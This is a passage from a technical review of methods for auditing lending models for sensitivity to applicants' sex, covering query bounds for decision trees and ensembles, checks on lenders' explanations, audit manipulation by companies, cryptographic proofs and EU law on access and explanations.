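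The published algorithm answers No when it reaches a preset number of queries, but the auditor doesn't know how large the tree is. If the limit is too low, the auditor may stop before finding the test on sex. If the limit is higher than the number of paths and the tree never tests sex, the algorithm will look forever for an unseen path. The auditor could solve both problems by keeping a list of known branches it hasn't yet followed and answering No as soon as the list is empty.

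### Tests that don't affect the decision

A more serious problem with Theorem 3.4 is that a tree can test a feature without being sensitive to it. Suppose a lender's tree refuses everyone with an income below 5, then tests the sex of everyone else but approves them whatever the result. The score is zero, but the path-following auditor answers Yes as soon as it sees the test for sex.

Standard training methods can easily produce such splits. Suppose that among people with incomes of 5 or more, 95% of the men and 80% of the women repaid their loans. Training methods favor splits that make the resulting groups more uniform on average, and splitting by sex does that here. The tree may therefore include a test for sex even though most people in both groups repaid and both leaves are labeled "approve".

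When a test on sex appears in a decision path, the auditor can submit the same application with the other sex. If the labels differ, the auditor has a responsive pair, which proves that the answer is Yes. If the labels match and both branches end immediately in leaves, this particular test is harmless. If there are more tests below, one matching pair isn't enough to show that, because the branches might give different labels to other applicants.

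The auditor can fix the problem completely by recovering the whole tree before deciding. The auditor then compares each box for men with each box for women and looks for pairs that overlap on the other features but have different labels. The total size of these overlaps also gives the score. Recovering the tree still takes on the order of V queries, so the bound in Theorem 3.4 still holds, but the auditor can no longer stop at the first test on sex. Asking the lender to merge neighbouring leaves with the same label would fix the simplest cases, but it would miss a test on sex followed by two identical sets of further tests.

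### Average queries for trees

The worst case matters less if auditors usually find the feature early. Yadav and colleagues trained trees of various depths on the same three datasets and ran both the path-following auditor and random testing 1,000 times on each tree. Each random testing run continued until it detected the tree's sensitivity to the feature of interest, which was sex for Adult and Credit Default and the type of wilderness area for Covertype.

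| Dataset and maximum depth | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Average queries, following paths | Average queries, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, 12 | 552 | 18 | 9 | 299 |
| Adult, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, 7 | 119 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Covertype, 9 | 383 | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| Covertype, 12 | 1,625 | 34 | 2 | 11 |
| Covertype, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
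| Credit Default, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default, 12 | 629 | 6 | 36 | 276 |
| Credit Default, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Following paths took far fewer queries than random testing on every tree, and on Adult and Covertype the size of the tree had little effect on the number of queries. A test near the top of a tree lies on many paths, so an auditor can find it quickly even when the tree has thousands of nodes.

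However, following paths ends when the auditor sees a test on the feature, while random testing ends when it finds a pair with different labels. Seeing a test is the easier target, which may account for some of the difference in query counts. Random testing eventually succeeded on all ten trees, so they all had scores above zero and Yes was the correct answer for each.

The answer may not have been very important, because so few pairs were responsive. Random testing needs 1/*s* pairs on average to find a responsive one, where *s* is the score. If the 248 for the smallest Adult tree counts individual queries, the score was about 0.8%, and if it counts pairs, about 0.4%. Both are below 1%, so an auditor working to ε = 0.01 could correctly have answered No. The same calculation gives a score of 0.1% or 0.2% for the largest Credit Default tree.

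All ten trees tested the feature of interest, so the averages don't measure how many queries a No takes. To answer No from decision paths, the auditor has to follow every one. The node counts in the table probably leave out the leaves, because a tree in which every test has two outcomes has an odd number of nodes in total, and several of the counts are even. If so, the number of paths is one more than the count. A tree as large as the smallest Adult tree but with no test on sex would then take 189 queries, and one as large as the largest Covertype tree but with no test on the feature of interest would take 4,197. Random testing at ε = 0.01 needs 598 queries for any tree, fewer than the number of paths in five of the ten, but its No is less certain.

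An auditor could answer No with fewer queries by tracking how much of the input space it has covered. If a path contains no test on sex, changing an applicant's sex leaves the applicant in the same box, so no pair in that box is responsive. Once such boxes contain at least 1 − ε of all pairs, the score can't exceed ε and the auditor can answer No, even if many small boxes remain unseen.

Yadav and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that anchors and decision paths help significantly "in the average-case". Their evidence is an average over repeated runs on a few trained models. In the preprint, they leave a theory of the average case to future work.

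### Ensembles of trees

Many lenders use ensembles, which add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, study how to find a responsive pair in such a model. They prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even when each tree consists of a single test, so no known method is fast in every case.

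Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, whether some of a set of whole numbers add up to a target *k*, into a question about sensitivity. Each number gets a yes-or-no feature and a one-test tree that adds the number to the total when the feature is on. One last tree tests the feature of interest and adds either −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Changing that feature moves the total from below zero to above it only if the numbers whose features are on add up to exactly *k*. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an auditor can compute the score of any single tree it can write down, but for a large ensemble the computation could be harder than the queries.

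In practice, software can often solve the problem anyway. Varshney and colleagues encode two copies of the ensemble as linear constraints, require the two inputs to agree on everything except the chosen features, and use a solver to search for inputs that receive different labels. Their tool, SViM, finished all 1,290 tests on two-label ensembles within an hour each, while two earlier tools timed out on 205 and 153 of them. SViM can handle ensembles of up to 800 trees.

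They also found that the pairs from an ordinary search may look nothing like real data. This matters for any sensitivity audit that weights all pairs equally, because the lender could dismiss a responsive pair as two applicants who would never exist. Steering the search towards regions with real data cut the average distance between the data and the pairs from 0.57 to 0.17. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) measure something closer to the score itself. They divide the input space into regions and count those where a small change to the chosen features can change the label.

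SViM needs every threshold and leaf value in the ensemble, which an auditor limited to queries doesn't have. Decision paths, one per tree for each query, would reveal the thresholds but not the leaf values, because Yadav and colleagues' paths end before the leaf and the lender returns only the final label.

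## Honest answers, secret models and use by regulators

All of these audits assume that the lender answers truthfully, but a lender that discriminates has a reason to lie. It might use one model for customers that considers sex and another for the auditor that ignores it, and no set of queries could reveal this. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the lender give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries. Someone would still have to check that the lender handed over the model it actually uses, perhaps by comparing the model's answers with decisions that real customers have received.

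### True labels with false explanations

Lying about labels is risky if the auditor already knows some of them, so a lender might return true labels but false explanations. Yadav and colleagues therefore look for ways to check the explanations.

To check an anchor, the auditor submits applications drawn from the part of the distribution D that lies inside the box, then compares the share that get the expected label with the precision the lender reported. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the share after *n* samples is wrong by Δ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Δ²n). Estimating the precision to within 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore takes 738 samples for a single anchor. Random testing at ε = 0.05 and the same confidence takes 59 pairs, or 118 queries, for the whole audit. With both tolerances at 0.01, the figures are 18,445 samples and 598 queries. Yadav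 and colleagues conclude that random testing is the better choice when the lender is likely to lie.

The comparison is slightly unfair to anchors. The analysis of linear classifiers uses only anchors with perfect precision, so a single application with the wrong label disproves the claimed precision. If the true precision is 0.95 or less, 59 samples will include such an application at least 95% of the time. But checking one anchor this way still takes half as many samples as a complete random test. An auditor who trusts the labels could ignore the anchors, since the worst-case guarantee for linear classifiers is the same without them.

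To check a counterfactual, the auditor first submits the returned point to confirm that it gets the other label. The auditor then draws random points from the ball centred on the query with the returned point on its boundary. If the returned point is the closest counterfactual, everything inside the ball has the query's label. If a drawn point has the other label, the auditor adopts it as the new candidate, shrinks the ball and repeats.

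This check weakens quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the boundary is flat and only half as far away as the lender claims. With three features, the region beyond the boundary fills about 16% of the ball, so the auditor needs six or seven draws on average to hit it. With 50 features, the region fills about 0.007% of the ball, and the auditor needs more than 14,000 draws on average.

The lie most useful to the lender is hard to catch even with three features. In the earlier example, the weights on income, debt and sex are (3, −4, 0.5) and the auditor submits (6, 2, 1). To hide the weight on sex, the lender returns the closest point that leaves sex unchanged, (4.74, 3.68, 1), which is only 0.5% further from the submitted point than the true counterfactual is. The auditor would need to try about 54,000 random points on average to find one that exposes the lie.

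For a linear classifier, the auditor can check this with far fewer queries. The returned point lies next to the boundary, where even a small weight on sex can change the decision. Moving slightly back towards the query gives an income of 4.75 and a debt of 3.67. The lender approves a man with these figures, whose total is 0.07, and refuses a woman, whose total is −0.43, so two queries are enough to expose the lie. If the weight favoured women, the auditor would find such a pair just on the other side of the boundary.

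This check doesn't need an explanation. An auditor who has one approval and one refusal for applicants of the same sex can keep halving the line between them until both ends are close to the boundary, then change the sex at each end. With five features on the scale that Yadav and colleagues use for their bounds, this takes about a dozen queries at ε = 0.01. The check does depend on true labels and a linear model.

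### Auditors who can't choose their inputs

Customers who pool their decisions and explanations can't invent applications as the auditor in XAudit does. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such a group could verify. Its auditor receives random inputs from the data distribution, with the model's label and a local explanation for each. A local explanation is a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. In an anchor, for example, the region is a box and the classifier gives every point in it the same label. The auditor has to estimate how often the explanations fail. An explanation fails if its classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share γ of the region.

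The difficulty depends on λ, the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. To test an explanation, the auditor has to see other inputs in the same region, and random inputs rarely fall in a small one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor, there is some model and set of anchors that requires a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/λ. With fewer, the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with a number of samples proportional to 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

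An explanation may have to cover a tiny region to be accurate. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 21 features, that is about one input in 3.5 billion. They think anchors can still be auditable when the data have few features.

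An auditor who can choose inputs avoids part of this problem by submitting applications from inside the box. The 738 samples are enough for a box of any size, but the auditor has to draw them from D restricted to the box. Someone with only a general sample of applicants would have to discard everyone outside the box, so for a box with coverage 0.06 they would need to draw about 12,300 applicants to keep 738.

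Even full knowledge of the model may not solve this. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn the average label in a region around each input, a task that includes checking anchors. It proves that learning these averages can be impossible even when the learner knows the model exactly, because they also depend on the unknown distribution of inputs. Many small, separate regions make the task harder, which supports the earlier negative result.

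### Switching models after the audit

A lender that answers honestly could still switch later to another model that fits its recorded answers. Yadav and colleagues state that their counterfactual, anchor and decision-tree audits are all manipulation-proof against such a switch, but their two-sentence argument has gaps.

The counterfactual audit is manipulation-proof only if the auditor requires the returned point to be the closest one to the query with the other label, as well as requiring the labels to match. Yan and Zhang's definition compares only labels, and one label rules out few linear classifiers. Elsewhere in the June 2023 preprint, Yadav and colleagues count a model as consistent with a counterfactual if it gives the right labels to both the query and the returned point, which is still too weak. Suppose a lender with weights (3, −4, 0) and b = 0 passes an audit of a man's application,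 then switches to weights (3, −4, 5) and b = −5. The total falls by 5 for women. For men, the 5 and the −5 cancel out, so both recorded labels stay the same and checking them doesn't reveal the change.

The anchor audit can end with many classifiers still possible, because the auditor stops once its estimate of the weights is within Δ of the truth. The claim that the audit is manipulation-proof assumes that only one model remains. The verdict may still be correct after a switch to another of the remaining classifiers. If the error bound holds for every one of them, the argument behind Theorem 3.3 makes the verdict correct for all of them, although their scores can differ.

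The decision-tree audit narrows the possibilities to a single model only if the auditor has seen every path, and it often stops much earlier. On the smallest Adult tree, it answered Yes after 11 queries on average, so most of the tree was still unknown. The lender could then change the unseen part and greatly increase the score. The lender could also change it so that the test on sex no longer affected any decision, which would lower the score to zero and make the Yes answer wrong.

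A No given early is even less secure. If a tree has 189 paths and the auditor stops at a limit of 100 queries, the lender can add tests on sex to all 89 unseen paths without contradicting any answer. The auditor can avoid this problem by waiting until boxes with no test on sex cover at least 1 − ε of all pairs.

Manipulation-proofness also doesn't stop a lender from switching to a model that contradicts its earlier answers. To detect the switch, someone would have to repeat the queries on the model the lender uses for customers.

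### Owners who recognise the auditor

Regulators often announce audits in advance, and companies can often tell which queries come from an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scam adverts, even though Meta had avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

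In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied companies that alter their answers to pass a test of demographic parity. Their auditor has some idea of what plausible answers look like and treats implausible ones as a sign of lying. They prove that this fails if the company knows the auditor's expectations, because the company can then choose plausible answers that pass the test. They therefore recommend that the auditor collect labelled cases, keep them secret, and flag the company if its answers contain too many errors on them.

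The company's best strategy is to change as few answers as possible while closing the gap between groups, so it can use ordinary methods for making a model fairer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with census data on employment and with photographs of celebrities. The manipulation could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They also measured how much unfairness a company could hide without being flagged when the auditor sampled between 100 and 5,000 cases. As the sample grew, this amount fell to zero when the model had to recognise smiling, an easy task with little room for honest error. In the other three settings, the company could still hide some unfairness even with the largest samples.

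A company can hide a small gap with very few lies. In an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, it can reduce the measured gap by 0.01 by changing two answers. Hiding feature sensitivity can be just as easy. If the sensitivity score is 0.01, 200 random pairs contain about two responsive pairs, and the company can hide both by changing one answer in each.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proposes hiding the audit inside a larger set of cases. The company gives an answer for every case, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read some of the answers without revealing which. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify answers across the whole set. To catch this, the auditor includes a few cases, called canaries, whose true answers it already knows. In simulations on three datasets,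 the method often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that hid half its gap.

If a company gives two false answers in 400 and fails to recognise 80% of the canaries, five canaries have only about a 2% chance of detecting an ordinary manipulation. Even with 50 canaries, detection remained very unlikely on a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

### Cryptographic proofs

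Yadav herself later criticised audits by query for three problems: the auditor can copy the confidential model from its answers, the company can swap models after the audit or use different ones for different inputs, and the result depends on the choice of reference data. The first two clearly apply to XAudit, where one counterfactual can reveal a whole linear model. The third applies less because the counterfactual audit needs no reference data, although anchors depend on the distribution the lender uses to build them.

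She proposed zero-knowledge proofs instead, in which the company shows that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a string that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the company from changing them later. For a linear classifier, the company could then in principle prove that the committed weight on sex is zero, and an auditor wouldn't need to submit any applications.

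*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is such a system for small neural networks. It gives each customer a certificate with a radius. Anyone whose features other than sex are within that distance of the customer's should get the same label as the customer. To compute the radius, the lender fixes sex at each possible value in turn and finds how far the decision boundary is from the customer's other features. The lender reports a lower bound on the smallest distance, because proving the exact distance would take much more computation. The proof also covers the customer's label, so customers can check that it came from the committed model.

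A certificate for one customer gives little information about the whole model. With the weights (3, −4, 0.5), a man with an income of 6 and a debt of 2 is 2.1 from the boundary, and a woman with the same figures is 2 from it, so his radius is 2 even though the model uses sex.

The method as printed also has a gap, because its main algorithm takes the smallest distance without checking whether the man and the woman get the same label. With a debt of 4.6, the lender approves the man and refuses the woman, so the correct radius is zero. The algorithm would instead report 0.02, the smaller of the two distances, 0.02 and 0.08. Proving the label for each possible sex would fix this.

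On German Credit, a dataset of loan applications, generating a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, and the proof was 43.5 KB. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of, for example, eight and two units. Yadav and colleagues assume that the network's architecture is public, and they left the commitment step to existing tools. Proofs for larger models may be feasible with other measures of fairness. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that bounds a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs. The system produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

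*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations. It uses LIME, which queries the model at random points near an input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The company and the customer both contribute to the random numbers, so the company can't choose points that make it look good. For networks with two layers of 16 units, standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, with proofs of up to 13 KB.

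ExpProof prevents false explanations but not misleading ones. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a biased model whose correctly computed explanations look harmless, and that preventing this would also require a proof about the training. ExpProof uses LIME, which doesn't return the closest counterfactual, so it can't directly remove the one-query audit's need to trust the lender. All of these systems also require the company's cooperation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider such methods more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary queries, and note that they have yet to be adopted.

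### Access and explanations under EU law

Yadav and colleagues don't analyse any law. Whether a regulator could use their audits depends on the access and explanations the law provides. The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for this category will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

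Article 74 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can also get the source code on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. An authority with these powers is in a much stronger position than the auditor in XAudit, because it may be able to read a linear model's weight on sex directly.

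Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't require a counterfactual. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it presumably has little practical effect before December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It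 added that the national court could accept an account of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Such an account resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require the closest one or specify a measure of distance. A lender could tell a refused applicant how much more income she would have needed without mentioning sex. An auditor who treated this as the closest counterfactual would wrongly answer No. The right covers only the applicant's own data, so she can't use it to test the same application with the sex changed to male.

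It is more realistic to assume that an authority knows the model class than that an applicant or a campaign group does, because an authority can look it up in the documentation. An authority with a working copy of the model could also submit any input and compute the counterfactuals itself. Neither right to an explanation gives outsiders these powers.

The law doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but it doesn't require a cryptographic commitment that would let customers check which model made their decision. An authority would have to compare the model it examined with the one in use, and repeat the comparison after updates.
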